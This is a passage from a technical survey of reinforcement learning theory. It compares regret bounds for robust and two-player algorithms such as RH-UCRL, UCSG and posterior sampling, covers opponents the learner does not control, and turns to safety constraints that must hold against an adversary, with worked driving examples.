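With the constants above, L_r = 1 and H = 10, C^H is about 1.4 × 10^7 and β^H is 1,024, so the bound is about 1.9 × 10^12 · √(T·Γ_T). If rewards lie between 0 and 1, regret cannot exceed about H·T = 10T, even for an algorithm that learns nothing. The bound falls below this limit only after roughly 3 × 10^22 × Γ_T episodes. At one second per episode and Γ_T = 1, that would take about 80,000 times the age of the universe.

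Each additional step in the horizon multiplies the number by at least 108. For the fifty-step approach to the stop line, it is about 4 × 10^104 × Γ_T. Using the growth factor of 5.2 from the middle of the proof instead of 10.4 lowers the ten-step figure to about 1.5 × 10^16 × Γ_T, which is still too large to be useful for training a car.

The bound is therefore no use for estimating training time or explaining why a robot learns something in 200 episodes. It does show that, in the limit of infinite data, RH-UCRL can't stay stuck on a fragile policy, whereas the midpoint adversary in the interval example can.

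The first part of the proof is more useful in practice because it contains no exponential factor. Lines 1, 2 and 4 imply that the regret in episode t is at most

min over π̄ of Jᵒ(πₜ, π̄) − Jᵖ(πₜ, π̄ₜ)

RH-UCRL computes both numbers anyway. In the interval example, their difference is 7 − 3 = 4 for A in the first episode and 5.5 − 4.5 = 1 for B in the second. If the model is calibrated and the planning is exact, a difference of 0.1 guarantees that the policy is within 0.1 of the best, however large C^H is.

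### Why noise can remove the exponential factor

Curi and colleagues discussed the exponential factor in 2020, when they proved the one-player version of the theorem for H-UCRL. They attributed it to making the algorithm practical. They show that the factor disappears from that part of the bound if the learner knows the relevant Lipschitz constant in advance. But this constant describes how fast future reward changes with the state, and in an unstable system it can itself grow exponentially with the horizon.

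Kakade, Krishnamurthy and colleagues (2020), in *Information Theoretic Regret Bounds for Online Nonlinear Control*, found a better way out for one agent. They assume Gaussian noise and write f as an unknown linear combination of known features, possibly infinitely many. With d features and costs between 0 and 1, the expected regret of their algorithm, LC³, is of order

√( d · (d + p) · H³ · T )

when d + p is at least H, leaving out logarithms. Their proof never follows two trajectories as they drift apart. It compares the probability distributions of the next state. If the noise has a standard deviation of 0.2 and the model's prediction is off by 0.002, the predicted and true distributions overlap almost completely. The car usually ends up in a state that the wrong model would have produced with nearly the same probability, and from there the comparison starts afresh. An error can therefore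 cost no more than the small share of cases that don't overlap, times the most that the rest of the episode can be worth. How strongly the dynamics stretch distances doesn't matter, and f doesn't even have to be continuous.

Less noise reduces the overlap but makes each observation more precise. The two effects nearly cancel, so the bound of Kakade and colleagues depends on the noise level only through a logarithm. The 2023 paper *Optimal Exploration for Model-Based RL in Nonlinear Systems* adapts the proof so that the bound holds with high probability, not just on average.

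The regret bound becomes smaller than the trivial bound only after about a billion episodes, given ten features, two state variables, ten steps, the largest constant the theorem allows and a plausible noise level.

Two papers on learned representations give another explanation of the same effect. *A Free Lunch from the Noise* (2021) shows that a nonlinear system with suitable noise is equivalent to a linear Markov decision process, in which the transition probabilities are linear in some set of features. *Spectral Representation-based Reinforcement Learning* (2025) writes out the factorisation for Gaussian noise. But the features depend on f, so the agent still has to learn them.

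Sukhija and colleagues also assume Gaussian noise. Their method adds an uncertainty bonus to the reward and, for a fixed horizon, has regret of order γ^(3/2)·√T. This is worse than the bound of Kakade and colleagues by a factor of √γ, but the planning is much easier. For more general noise, they report removing a factor of γ^H from the H-UCRL bound.

### Do the better bounds cover two players?

Some do, under different assumptions about the environment. The table leaves out constants and logarithms.

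| Work | Players | Regret over T episodes | Main conditions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Curi and colleagues, RH-UCRL | Two | C^H · β^H · H^(3/2) · √(T·Γ_T) | Smooth dynamics, rewards and policies |
| Kakade and colleagues | One | √(d·(d + p)·H³·T) | Gaussian noise, known features for f |
| Sukhija and colleagues | One | γ^(3/2) · √T, for fixed H | Gaussian noise, known kernel for f |

*Learning Two-Player Mixture Markov Games* (Li, Zhou and colleagues, 2022) proves a regret bound of order d·H²·√T for zero-sum games, where d measures the complexity of the function class. A refined version of the algorithm reduces H² to H^(3/2). The paper measures regret by the *duality gap*, the amount the agent could gain by switching to its best response plus the amount the adversary could gain by switching to its own. Neither amount can be negative, so a bound on the duality gap also bounds the robust regret.

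Li and colleagues' result doesn't apply directly to a car with unknown dynamics f, because it requires transition probabilities that are linear in known features. A simple model that meets this requirement is a mixture of known simulators with unknown weights, such as simulators for dry, wet and icy roads. In Curi and colleagues' model, the unknown f appears inside the formula for the noise distribution, and the transition probabilities aren't linear in f.

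Zhou and Wei obtain a bound for two players that grows in proportion to H, even when the transition model may shift between training and deployment. The bound requires two strong conditions. Their set of candidate value functions must be closed, meaning that applying a worst-case planning step to one candidate yields another. The training data must also cover the situations that the worst-case model leads to. If this coverage comes only from episodes in which one player deviates to its best response, the bound for their linear setting weakens from √T to T^(2/3). Low regret, as they define it, doesn't guarantee that either policy is good against its worst opponent.

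For more than two players, Sessa and colleagues reuse the lemma on diverging trajectories from the H-UCRL proof, so the compounding comes back.

None of these papers states a bound for RH-UCRL that is polynomial in the horizon, but combining their arguments gives one. The first part of the RH-UCRL proof doesn't involve the horizon. The second part concerns a fixed pair of policies, which acts like a single policy with the joint action (a, ā). *On Reward-Free RL with Kernel and Neural Function Approximations* (2021) uses the same device to extend a kernel-based proof from one agent to a Markov game.

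Suppose that rewards lie between 0 and 1 and that every state variable has independent Gaussian noise with standard deviation ν. If two such distributions have centres a distance Δ apart, they differ in at most a share Δ/(2ν) of their probability. A one-step error of up to 2β·σ then costs at most H·β·σ/ν in expected reward. Summing over the steps and over both estimates, and applying Cauchy–Schwarz as before, gives

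R_T ≤ (2β_T/ν) · H^(3/2) · √(T · Γ_T)

The factor L_r·C^H·β^H shrinks to β/ν. With β = 2, ν = 0.2 and H = 10, this bound becomes smaller than the trivial one after about 4,000 × Γ_T episodes instead of 3 × 10^22 × Γ_T. It also does not require the players' policies to be smooth, but it does depend on the noise assumption. If a car's position follows exactly from its speed, with no noise of its own, the distributions of the next state may not overlap at all, and the argument fails.

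### Calibration and the right kernel

All these proofs need a calibrated model. For Gaussian processes, the user has to know both the complexity limit B discussed earlier and a kernel that suits f.

Experiments by Kakade and colleagues show how much the choice of kernel matters. They ran a Thompson sampling version of their algorithm with generic random features on six simulated tasks, and it ranked first or second among eleven algorithms on five of them. On the sixth, a one-legged hopper that makes and breaks contact with the ground, it ranked seventh, with an average return of about −1,000, compared with about 3,000 for a planner with the true model. A simulated arm and hand that had to lift a ball made no progress with random features, but succeeded within ten attempts when the features were the predictions of six physics simulators with different guesses about the ball. Building in knowledge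 about the system can therefore satisfy the premise, but a generic kernel doesn't guarantee it.

There is no proof that neural networks are calibrated or that Γ_T is sublinear for them, so the guarantee for an ensemble depends on both assumptions.

The known bounds on information gain require a bounded state space, but Gaussian noise can in principle move the state arbitrarily far. In 2020, Curi and colleagues proved that the states stay within a bounded region with high probability. For the squared-exponential kernel, using this region adds only logarithmic factors to the regret.

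### Smooth dynamics, rewards and players

Real systems have jumps. A tyre loses much of its grip at the edge of an ice patch, and a foot either touches the ground or doesn't. Curi and colleagues reply that any method that fits a continuous model needs continuous dynamics, and that common networks and kernels give smooth predictions. But smooth predictions don't make the real dynamics smooth. The result of Kakade and colleagues is a stronger reply because it allows jumps in f if the features contain them.

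The same problem can arise with rewards. The braking car from the first section gets a large penalty for rolling over the line. If the penalty jumps to its full value at the line, L_r is infinite and the theorem gives no guarantee. A designer can make the penalty increase gradually, but if it rises from 0 to 100 within ten centimetres, L_r is still 1,000 per metre.

The condition on the adversary is the one most likely to matter for robustness. An adversary that makes the road icy whenever the car is slower than 20 km/h has a jump in its policy, so the theorem doesn't cover it. A larger L_π̄ allows steeper policies, but raising it from 1 to 10 in the numerical example multiplies the regret bound by 45 million. An adversary that sets only the car's mass doesn't react to the state, so L_π̄ is 0 and C^H falls from 14 million to 1.9 million.

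Designers can justify the restriction when the disturbance is physical, since temperature and tyre wear don't jump in response to the car's speed. The justification is weak for a hostile driver, who has no reason to act smoothly. The robust value covers only the worst case among smooth adversaries. The noise-based argument above avoids the restriction where its own assumption holds.

### Exact planning, known rewards and resets

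The proof assumes that RH-UCRL solves its max-min problems exactly, and the second and fourth inequalities fail if it doesn't. Kakade and colleagues note that even the one-player version of optimistic planning is NP-hard in general, and then assume a solver for it. The usual justification for assuming a solver is that it separates the question of how much data a learner needs from how much computation it needs. Planning errors add to the bound. In Zhou and Wei's analysis, an error of ε in solving the game at each state adds about H·ε per episode.

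Knowing the reward is a mild assumption when an engineer writes the reward function, but less so when the reward depends on people's judgments, such as how comfortable a ride was. Curi and colleagues say that standard techniques extend their results to unknown rewards. *UBP2* (2026) proves a regret bound for a single agent that learns both the dynamics and the reward with Gaussian processes. The bound depends on the information gains of both models and is sublinear if a further error term grows slowly enough.

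RH-UCRL also requires the system to return to the same known state after every episode. This is realistic for a test car, which can drive back to the start, but not for a delivery robot in city traffic, which can't be reset. For a single agent, *NeoRL* (2024) proves a regret bound of order γ·√T without resets, where T counts single steps and the benchmark is the best average cost. Sukhija and colleagues get a similar result with an easier planning problem. Their agent changes its policy only after it has passed through enough uncertain states, much as UCRL2 waits until a visit count has doubled. Neither result includes an adversary, which would make the problem harder because it may try to push the system into a state from which it can't quickly return.

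### Control of the adversary during training

The fourth inequality holds because the learner chooses and executes π̄ₜ. If someone else controls the adversary, they may never use the move that would expose a weakness, and the gap for the pair that played is then weak evidence of the agent's robust value.

How serious this is depends on what the adversary represents. In the action-robust setting, it only alters the agent's own commands, so a few lines of software can act as the adversary on a real car. Testers can change a parameter such as mass by loading sandbags, and a test track can offer several surfaces, although it can't switch from asphalt to ice ten times a second. A simulator allows any adversary, but the result then depends on the simulator's accuracy. Other drivers are the hardest to control. A company can hire people to block merges on a closed track, but the learner can't choose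 how other drivers behave on a public road.

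## Opponents that the learner does not control

An *opponent* is a player whose moves the learner doesn't choose, such as another driver on a public road. Because the learner can't set up the tests it would like, most of the theory is about how much reward it collects while it learns. The results depend on what that reward is compared with.

### Four ways to measure regret

*Learning Markov Games with Adversarial Opponents* (Liu, Wang and Jin, 2022) gives an example from rock-paper-scissors, where a win earns 1, a draw 0 and a loss −1. The opponent plays rock for the first K/2 rounds and paper for the next K/2. An agent that plays the equilibrium strategy picks each move at random with equal probability and averages 0 against any opponent. An agent that always plays paper wins every round in the first half and draws every round in the second, so it earns K/2 in total.

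Robust regret ignores these earnings and asks how badly each of the agent's policies could have done. Three other measures start from the actual return J(πₖ, π̄ₖ) of the two policies that met in episode k:

- *Regret against the game's value* is Σ [V* − J(πₖ, π̄ₖ)], where V* is the expected return when both players play optimally.
- *Hindsight regret*, or external regret, is the maximum over π of Σ [J(π, π̄ₖ) − J(πₖ, π̄ₖ)]. It compares the agent with the best fixed policy against the moves that the opponent actually made.
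- *Policy regret* is the maximum over π of Σ [J(π, the opponent's response to π) − J(πₖ, π̄ₖ)]. It counts how the opponent would have reacted if the agent had used π all along.

In the example, V* is 0. Always playing paper has a robust value of −1, because an opponent could always play scissors.

| Regret over K rounds | Equilibrium play | Always paper |
|---|---|---|
| Robust | 0 | K |
| Against the game's value | 0 | −K/2 |
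| Hindsight | K/2 | 0 |
| Policy, if the opponent's plan is fixed | K/2 | 0 |

Regret against the game's value is the most lenient measure. It can't exceed robust regret, because the actual opponent does no more damage than the worst one, or hindsight regret, because the equilibrium policy earns at least V* against any opponent. As the table shows, robust regret and hindsight regret can differ so much that one is low while the other is high.

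Policy regret differs from hindsight regret only if the opponent reacts. Suppose a car tries to merge in front of the same driver every day. If the driver yields, the car earns 3 by pushing in and 2 by waiting. If the driver blocks, it earns 1 by pushing in and 0 by waiting. The driver yields if the car waited the day before and blocks if it pushed in. A car that always pushes in is blocked and earns 1 a day. Its hindsight regret is zero, because waiting would have earned 0 against those same blocks. Its policy regret is about 1 a day, because if it had always waited, the driver would have yielded and it would have earned 2 a day.

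Robust regret is a special case of policy regret. Nguyen-Tang and Arora (2024), in *Learning in Markov Games with Adaptive Adversaries*, consider an opponent that always plays the response that is worst for the agent's current policy. Against this opponent, both terms in the policy regret are robust values.

### Why control matters

In the earlier interval example, policy A earns 5.8 against the move x and 3.5 against y, while policy B earns 5.5 and 5. Suppose the opponent plays x in every episode and the agent always uses A, earning 5.8. The game's value is 5, so the agent's regret against that value is −0.8 per episode, but its robust regret is 1.5, as with the midpoint adversary.

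A better algorithm can't fix this. In a second world, the earlier variant, A earns 8 against y and each use of B loses 0.8. While the opponent plays x, the data look the same in both worlds, so the agent uses A equally often in both. If it uses A in a share q of the episodes, it loses 1.5q per episode on average in the first world and 0.8(1 − q) in the second. Whatever q is, at least one of these losses is 0.52 or more. Robust regret therefore grows linearly in at least one of the worlds, while an agent that always uses A has no regret against the game's value in either.

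A shared model of the dynamics helps only if data collected under x also give information about y. They don't in a finite game where each combination of actions has its own transition probabilities.

Learning is harder when the opponent does not always do as much harm as it could. If it always gave the worst response to the agent's current policy, robust regret would equal regret against the game's value, and the agent would discover its weaknesses from the losses they caused. For example, a driver who yields throughout a year of testing and first blocks the car after it goes on sale is much more dangerous to a learner than one who blocks every day.

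### UCSG

UCSG (Upper Confidence Stochastic Game) extends UCRL2 to two players. It learns a game with S states and A pairs of actions, with one action in each pair for the agent and one for the opponent. The game never resets, so T counts single steps. The agent knows the rewards, which lie between 0 and 1, and sees the opponent's action after each step. The opponent may use any rule, including one that depends on the full history. Regret is T times the game's long-run average value, minus the total reward the agent collected.

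Like UCRL2, the algorithm of Wei and colleagues builds confidence regions from visit counts and starts a new phase whenever a count doubles. It keeps a separate count for each pair of actions in each state, and its plausible set contains every game that fits the regions.

The confidence regions combine two limits. One restricts the sum of the absolute differences between the true and observed probabilities, as in UCRL2. The other restricts each probability separately and is much tighter for rare events. If an event occurs in 1% of 10,000 observations, the second limit allows an error of about 0.7 percentage points at a typical confidence level, compared with 2.2 for a limit that does not depend on the event's frequency.

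At the start of each phase, the agent picks the plausible game with the highest value, up to a small error, and computes its own optimal policy for that game. Wei and colleagues combine these two steps in an *extended game*, where the agent chooses transition probabilities from the confidence region as well as an action, while the opponent chooses only an action. An optimal policy in this game is optimistic about the dynamics and pessimistic about the opponent, like the first step of RH-UCRL.

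The agent solves the extended game by *max-min value iteration*. It starts with a guess of each state's value. For each state, it then fills in a table with one row for each of its actions and one column for each of the opponent's. Each entry is the immediate reward plus the expected value of the next state under the most favourable plausible probabilities. The value of this small game becomes the new value of the state, and the procedure repeats until the values settle. For example, if the rows are (2, 5) and (4, 3), the agent should play the first action a quarter of the time, which guarantees an average of 3.5. UCRL2 has no opponent, so its table has a single column and it picks the largest entry.

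The opponent may not play the strategy that the agent planned for, but any other strategy can only raise the reward predicted by the optimistic game. The difficult part of the proof is handling errors in the transition probabilities, which have a larger effect when some states are much better than others. With one player, this difference between states is at most the diameter D, because otherwise an agent in a bad state could gain by moving to a good one. With two players, that argument covers only the worst opponent in the optimistic game, and the real one may behave differently. Wei and colleagues therefore replace the opponent's changing behaviour during a phase with its average behaviour in each state, which is a fixed policy used only in the proof.

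### Two bounds and the opponent who locks the door

UCSG has two regret bounds, which hold with high probability and leave out constants and logarithms.

The first bound is Õ(D³S⁵A + DS√(AT)). It holds if the expected time to get from any state to any other is at most D, whatever fixed policies the two players use. Under this condition, neither player can keep the game from reaching a given state.

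The second bound is Õ((DS²AT²)^(1/3)), which grows as T^(2/3). It assumes only that for every fixed policy of the opponent, the agent has some policy that reaches any state from any other in an expected time of at most D. The proof divides the run into imaginary episodes of H steps. Ignoring what happens after each episode adds about TD/H to the total regret, and model errors add about S√(HAT). The best choice of H balances these two terms.

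With ten states, a diameter of 10 and four pairs of actions, the first bound starts at 400 million. If the hidden constants are similar, its faster rate makes it smaller than the second bound only after about 170 billion steps.

Sublinear regret is impossible without some assumption of this kind. Suppose the opponent can trap the agent in a bad state, as when a lorry boxes in a parked car and never moves. The best policy might be never to park there, but an agent that doesn't know this yet will park there with some probability, and then lose the same amount at every later step. Wang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning for Online Resource Allocation Against an Adaptive Adversary*, prove something similar for a seller whose stock runs down and is never replenished. Early mistakes can cause losses that grow linearly with the length of the selling season, so instead of minimising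 regret, the researchers maximise worst-case revenue against an adversary that they train in simulation.

### R-MAX and self-play

Brafman and Tennenholtz published R-MAX, an earlier optimistic algorithm for the same setting, in 2002. It assumes that any combination of state and actions it hasn't tried often enough gives the maximum reward. The user must specify in advance the permitted error ε and a *mixing time*, the number of steps a policy needs to get within ε of its long-run average. As Wei and colleagues translate the results, R-MAX needs on the order of D³S²A/ε⁶ steps, and UCSG needs DS²A/ε³. With D = 10 and ε = 0.1, the first number is 100,000 times the second.

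That figure for UCSG comes from a version in which the learner controls both players. It picks their policies in the same two steps as RH-UCRL, but it came four years earlier and is for finite games. For this version, Wei and colleagues bound the number of steps in which the agent's policy falls short of the best worst-case reward by more than ε, so the guarantee covers the agent's worst case as well as the reward it earns. The bound is D³S⁵A + D²S²A/ε² under the stronger assumption. Under the weaker one, it is DS²A/ε³, provided that the opponent can also reach every state.

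*Online Learning in Unknown Markov Games* (Tian, Wang and colleagues, 2020) calls this the *self-play* setting and recommends it for training in a simulator. It lists three generations of optimistic methods for episodic games. Ignoring the horizon and logarithms, they find an approximate equilibrium after S²AB/ε², SAB/ε² and S(A + B)/ε² episodes. From here on, A counts only the agent's actions and B the opponent's. If each player has ten actions, the second generation needs 100·S/ε² episodes and the third needs 20·S/ε². No method can improve on the third bound's dependence on S, A, B and ε.

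According to *Near-Optimal Last-Iterate Convergence for Zero-Sum Games with Bandit Feedback and Opponent Actions* (2026), the total duality gap of optimistic self-play grows only as the square root of time when each player sees the other's actions. As explained earlier, the duality gap bounds robust regret, so robust regret under this self-play grows no faster than that.

### Posterior sampling

*Learning Zero-sum Stochastic Games with Posterior Sampling* (Jafarnia-Jahromi, Jain and Nayyar, 2021) applies Thompson sampling to games. The agent draws one game at random from the *posterior*, which is the probability distribution over possible games given a prior and the data so far, and plays the equilibrium policy for that game. It draws a new game when a visit count has doubled or when the current phase has lasted longer than the previous one. This method is easier to compute than UCSG because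 the planner solves one ordinary game at a time.

The method needs no deliberate optimism. Given the data, the sampled game and the true game have the same distribution, so on average they have the same value. Because the agent plays an equilibrium policy of the sampled game, no opponent could push the agent's average reward in that game below the game's value. The remaining regret comes from differences between the two games' transition probabilities, which shrink as data accumulates.

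Under UCSG's weaker assumption, the regret is of order W·S·√(MT), where M is the number of pairs of actions and W limits how much more valuable one state can be than another in the long run. W is at most D, so this bound improves UCSG's rate from T^(2/3) to √T. But it applies to regret averaged over the prior, whereas UCSG's bounds hold for every game that satisfies their assumptions. A learner whose prior gives little weight to the true game may have much higher regret.

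Yueh, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Bayesian Learning in Episodic Zero-Sum Games*, reset the game after H steps, which removes the need for the assumption about reaching every state. Against an arbitrary opponent, the expected regret over K episodes is at most 37·H·S·√(A·B·H·K·log(SABHK)).

They tested the method in a game of chase on a 3 × 3 grid, with 81 states and ten steps per episode. The sampling agent tried to stay away from its pursuer. Over 50 runs, its regret was highest against a pursuer that knew the true game and played the equilibrium, and lowest against one that responded to the agent's average past behaviour. When both players used posterior sampling, regret stayed near zero. Rewards were between 0 and 1, so regret can't exceed 10 per episode, and the bound falls below that limit only after about 49 billion episodes.

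The strongest pursuer in this test plays a fixed strategy that is optimal against a perfect agent. It doesn't look for mistakes in the agent's current policy, so it isn't the worst case, and the experiment provides little evidence about robust regret.

### When the agent can't see the opponent's actions

A self-driving car may be unable to detect whether the driver ahead braked or only eased off the accelerator. Tian and colleagues study games in which the agent sees only the states and its own rewards. It can't learn the transition probabilities for each pair of actions, even from unlimited data, because it never knows which pair occurred. Their method, a form of *V-learning*, instead keeps one value estimate for each state and a set of weights on the agent's own actions there, and shifts the weights toward actions that turned out well. Its regret against the game's value grows as K^(2/3)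 and doesn't depend on how many actions the opponent has.

The rate was hard to improve because the value estimates lag behind the opponent. *Near-Optimal $\sqrt{K}$-Regret for Online Learning in Uninformed Markov Games* (Liu, Luo and colleagues, 2026) gives an example with two steps per episode. The opponent causes no loss at the second step until the last K^(2/3) of the K episodes, when it causes a loss of 1 in each. If K is a million, those are the last 10,000 episodes. The running average of the loss reaches only 0.01 by the end, so the estimates that the first step receives during those episodes add up to at most 100, although the agent loses 10,000. If the agent forgets old data faster, its estimates become noisier.

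Their new algorithm keeps a large collection of guesses about the value of every state, and learns which guesses to trust and how to combine their policies. It achieves regret of order H^(3/2)·S·√(AK), the first √K rate that holds against every opponent in this setting. It needs a lot of computation, because the collection can contain (HK + 1)^S guesses, which is about 10^40 for ten states, ten steps and a thousand episodes.

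| Episodic method | Sees opponent's actions | Regret against the game's value |
|---|---|---|
| Tian and colleagues, Q-learning | Yes | H^(5/2) · √(S·A·B·K) |
| Yueh and colleagues, posterior sampling | Yes | H^(3/2) · S · √(A·B·K), averaged over the prior |
| Tian and colleagues, V-learning | No | K^(2/3) |
| Liu, Luo and colleagues | No | H^(3/2) · S · √(A·K) |

*Online Learning for Uninformed Markov Games*, by the same group earlier that year, proposed a stricter benchmark, which is the value of a game in which the opponent may use only the policies it actually played. In the rock-paper-scissors example these are rock and paper, and the agent can guarantee 1/3 per round by playing paper two thirds of the time and scissors one third. The benchmark over K rounds is therefore K/3, between the game's value of 0 and the K/2 that the best fixed move earns. If the opponent never changes its policy,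 regret against this benchmark equals hindsight regret. The √K bound in the table also holds for this benchmark.

Games with only one state allow far lower regret. *Polylogarithmic Nash Regret in Matrix Games with Bandit Feedback* (2026) shows that an agent that sees the opponent's actions can keep its regret against the game's value to a power of log T, with constants that depend on the game. The benchmark in *Adversarial Learning in Games with Bandit Feedback* (2026) is the best value the agent can guarantee without randomising, which is also the benchmark for RH-UCRL's deterministic policies. One of that paper's algorithms picks the row whose smallest upper confidence bound is largest, as RH-UCRL does when it picks its agent's policy.

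### Limits on hindsight regret

An agent that only matches the game's value earns less reward than it could when the opponent plays badly. To keep hindsight regret low, the agent must exploit such an opponent, and the time this takes can grow exponentially with the number of steps in the game.

Tian and colleagues prove a lower bound on regret when the opponent's actions are hidden, using a game that works like a combination lock. The agent gets a reward only at the end, and only if it chose correctly at every one of H steps. The opponent scrambles the states so that they reveal nothing about which choices were right. The agent therefore has to guess the whole combination from 2^H possibilities, and its regret is at least of order min(√(2^H·K), K).

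Liu, Wang and Jin show that seeing the opponent's actions doesn't remove the problem. They construct a game with a constant number of states and actions in which the opponent follows a single fixed rule. Over K episodes of H steps each, the regret against the best fixed policy is at least of order min(K, 2^H). With 50 steps per episode, regret can therefore grow linearly for about the first 10^15 episodes.

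The proof turns a problem with hidden states into a game. In a *partially observable* decision process, the agent sees only clues about the true state, and the probability of the next clue depends on all the earlier clues and actions. Liu, Wang and Jin let the opponent produce the clues. At every second step, the opponent's action determines the next visible state. The opponent remembers the whole episode, so it can draw each clue with the right probability, and the agent can't tell the game from the original problem. Some problems with hidden states are known to require exponentially many episodes, so some of these games do too.

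Even an opponent without memory can force regret of at least order min(K, 2^H)/H. Before each episode, it picks one of H policies at random, and the agent doesn't know which. Each policy depends only on the current state. Liu, Luo and colleagues state in their November 2026 paper that sublinear hindsight regret is well established when the agent sees the opponent's actions. These lower bounds contradict that claim unless the number of episodes may be exponential in H. The paper cites UCSG among the results for visible actions, but UCSG has regret bounds only against the game's value.

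The agent can do better if the opponent reveals its full policy after each episode, as a published driving program might, because the agent can then estimate how every alternative would have done. In the algorithm of Liu, Wang and Jin, the agent gives each candidate policy a weight and uses the weights to draw one for the next episode. After the episode, it computes an optimistic estimate of what each candidate would have earned against the revealed policy, and raises the weights of candidates with high estimates. If the candidates are all the policies that depend only on the current state, the hindsight regret is of order √(H⁴S²MK) whatever policies the opponent uses, where M is again the number of pairs of actions.

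The agent can also compete with policies that have a memory, but only if the opponent sticks to a limited set of policies. The regret still grows as √K if that set is fixed, and stays sublinear if the set expands more slowly than √K. Without such a limit, the exponential barrier applies again, even in a game with one state and two actions per player. Suppose the agent earns 1 if its last action matches the opponent's last action, and the opponent draws a random sequence of actions before each episode. No learner can expect to earn more than 1/2 per episode, but in hindsight some policy could have used the opponent's first H − 1 actions to recognise each sequence and predict its last action.

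These √K results concern how much data the agent needs, not computing time. With ten states, ten steps and two actions, there are 2^100 (about 10^30) candidate policies to weigh. Liu, Wang and Jin prove that no fast algorithm can achieve sublinear regret in general, unless a widely held belief in complexity theory is wrong. This holds even if the agent knows the game and the opponent picks from a short, known list of policies and reveals each choice.

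### Opponents that react

Policy regret is the natural measure for the driver who yields to a patient car, but it requires the agent to learn how the opponent reacts. Nguyen-Tang and Arora prove three barriers to this learning.

An opponent with unlimited memory can treat the agent badly forever because of the policy the agent played in the first episode. The agent can't undo that mistake, so its policy regret is linear. Limiting the opponent's memory isn't enough if its rule can change from one episode to the next. Even an opponent that ignores the agent's past policies can then force regret that is exponential in the horizon. Policy regret and hindsight regret are equal in this case because the opponent doesn't react to the agent.

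The third barrier applies to an opponent with a short memory and a fixed rule. Its response to one policy may reveal nothing about its response to another, even if the two policies differ in only one state. The agent has to try every policy, and its regret is at least of order min(K, number of policies). Seeing the opponent's policy after each episode doesn't help, because the agent needs to know how the opponent would have responded to a policy it didn't use.

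Nguyen-Tang and Arora therefore assume that the opponent is *consistent*: if two of the agent's policies prescribe the same action in some state at some step, the opponent responds to both in the same way there. If the opponent remembers several episodes, this applies to sequences of policies. When the opponent responds only to the current policy, and there are ten states, ten steps and two actions, the agent has 200 responses to learn instead of 10^30. The policy regret is then of order H³S²AB + √(H⁵SA²BK).

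Against an opponent that remembers the agent's last m policies, the agent has to change its policy rarely. Before testing a new policy, it plays that policy for m − 1 episodes without recording anything, so that the opponent forgets the earlier ones. The regret bound still grows as √K, but it also contains a factor of 1/√d, where d is the smallest positive probability with which any policy reaches any combination of state and action. If d is one in a million, this factor makes the bound a thousand times larger. Nguyen-Tang and Arora suspect that some dependence on d is unavoidable but couldn't prove it.

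They defend consistency as natural for opponents that pursue their own interests, but this is doubtful in games with several steps. Suppose a hostile driver can force the car into the left or the right lane, and the car handles one of them badly. The driver's best move depends on what the car will do later, so two policies for the car that choose the same action now can call for different responses from the driver. The worst-case adversary in the definition of robust value generally isn't consistent, so the √K result doesn't cover it. The simpler methods that compete with the game's value do cover it if it always plays the response that is worst for the agent.

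*Minimax-Optimal Policy Regret in Partially Observable Markov Games* (Arora, 2026) replaces consistency with a smoothness condition. A small change in the agent's policy, measured by the opponent's predictions of the agent's actions, may change the opponent's response only a little. The agent may observe the state only partially, provided that a few consecutive observations are informative enough. The algorithm picks an optimistic model of both the world and the opponent, keeps to one policy for a stretch of episodes, and ends the stretch early if the data contradict the model. Its policy regret grows as √K, which matches a lower bound in its dependence on the number of episodes and the complexity of the models. A variant allows the opponent's memory to fade gradually instead of ending after m episodes.

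Smoothness also excludes the worst-case adversary. In the lane game, that adversary blocks the left lane if the agent goes left with probability 51%, and the right lane if the probability is 49%, so a tiny change in the agent's policy reverses the adversary's response.

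## Safety constraints that must hold against the adversary

So far the agent has had one goal, a high return. A car merging into a busy lane has two goals, to arrive soon and to keep its distance from other cars. A designer could put both into the reward, but would then have to decide how many seconds of travel time are worth one near miss. A *constraint* avoids that decision by setting a minimum level of safety, and the agent looks for the highest return among the policies that meet it.

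### Constrained decision processes

A *constrained Markov decision process* has a second score beside the reward. This *utility* u is a number between 0 and 1 at each step, for example 1 whenever the car keeps a safe distance. With J_r(π) for the expected return of a policy and J_u(π) for its expected total utility in an episode, the problem without an adversary is

maximise J_r(π) subject to J_u(π) ≥ b

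The constraint applies to an average over episodes. With fifty steps per episode and b = 45, a policy still satisfies it if it keeps its distance throughout nine episodes out of ten and crashes at the start of the tenth.

The usual solution gives safety a weight λ and maximises the *Lagrangian*, J_r + λ(J_u − b). A *primal-dual* method alternates between improving the policy with λ fixed and adjusting λ, which rises when the policy violates the constraint and falls when the policy meets it with a margin. Each planning step is easy because r + λu can be treated as a single reward. Liu, Li and Yang (2026), in *Near-Optimal Sample Complexity for Online Constrained MDPs*, show that for finite problems a method of this kind needs about S·A·H³/ε² episodes to come within ε of the best return while violating the constraint by at most ε. Up to logarithmic factors, this matches the number needed without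 a constraint. If the final policy must not violate the constraint at all, the number is S·A·H⁵/(ε²ζ²), where the *Slater constant* ζ is the largest margin by which any policy meets the constraint. For H = 50 and ζ = 5, this is 100 times as many episodes.

Papers differ in how they count violations during learning. Liu and colleagues add up the shortfalls and surpluses of all episodes, so safe episodes can make up for unsafe ones. If b = 2 and the policies alternate between utilities of 1 and 3, the sum stays near zero although every second episode is unsafe. The stricter measure is

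V_T = Σ [b − J_u(πₜ)]₊, where [x]₊ is x if x is positive and 0 otherwise

It gives 0.5 per episode on average in this example.

Xiong, Du and Huang (2023), in *Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning with Step-wise Violation Constraints*, go further and count every unsafe step, so a safe step can't make up for an unsafe one even in the same episode. Their agent must also recognise states that are not yet unsafe but leave no safe way out, such as a car at 50 km/h five metres from the stop line. The algorithm works backwards from the unsafe states and marks any state in which every action might lead to a marked one. Over T steps, its total violation is of order √(S·T), plus a term that doesn't grow with T. This requirement is very strict, because a feasible policy must have no chance of reaching an unsafe state. No policy would qualify under Gaussian noise, which can in principle push the car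 anywhere.

### Two worst cases instead of one

Ganguly and colleagues require the constraint to hold whatever the adversary does:

maximise over π [ min over π̄ of J_r(f, π, π̄) ] subject to min over π̄ of J_u(f, π, π̄) ≥ b

The formula contains two minima, and a different adversary may attain each one. Suppose b = 2 and the adversary can choose between ice and wind. Each entry below gives the return, then the utility.

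| | Ice | Wind |
|---|---|---|
| Fast policy | 5, 1 | 2, 4 |
| Slow policy | 1.5, 3 | 1.5, 3 |

The fast policy has the higher robust value, 2 against 1.5, but its utility on ice is only 1, so the slow policy is the right answer.

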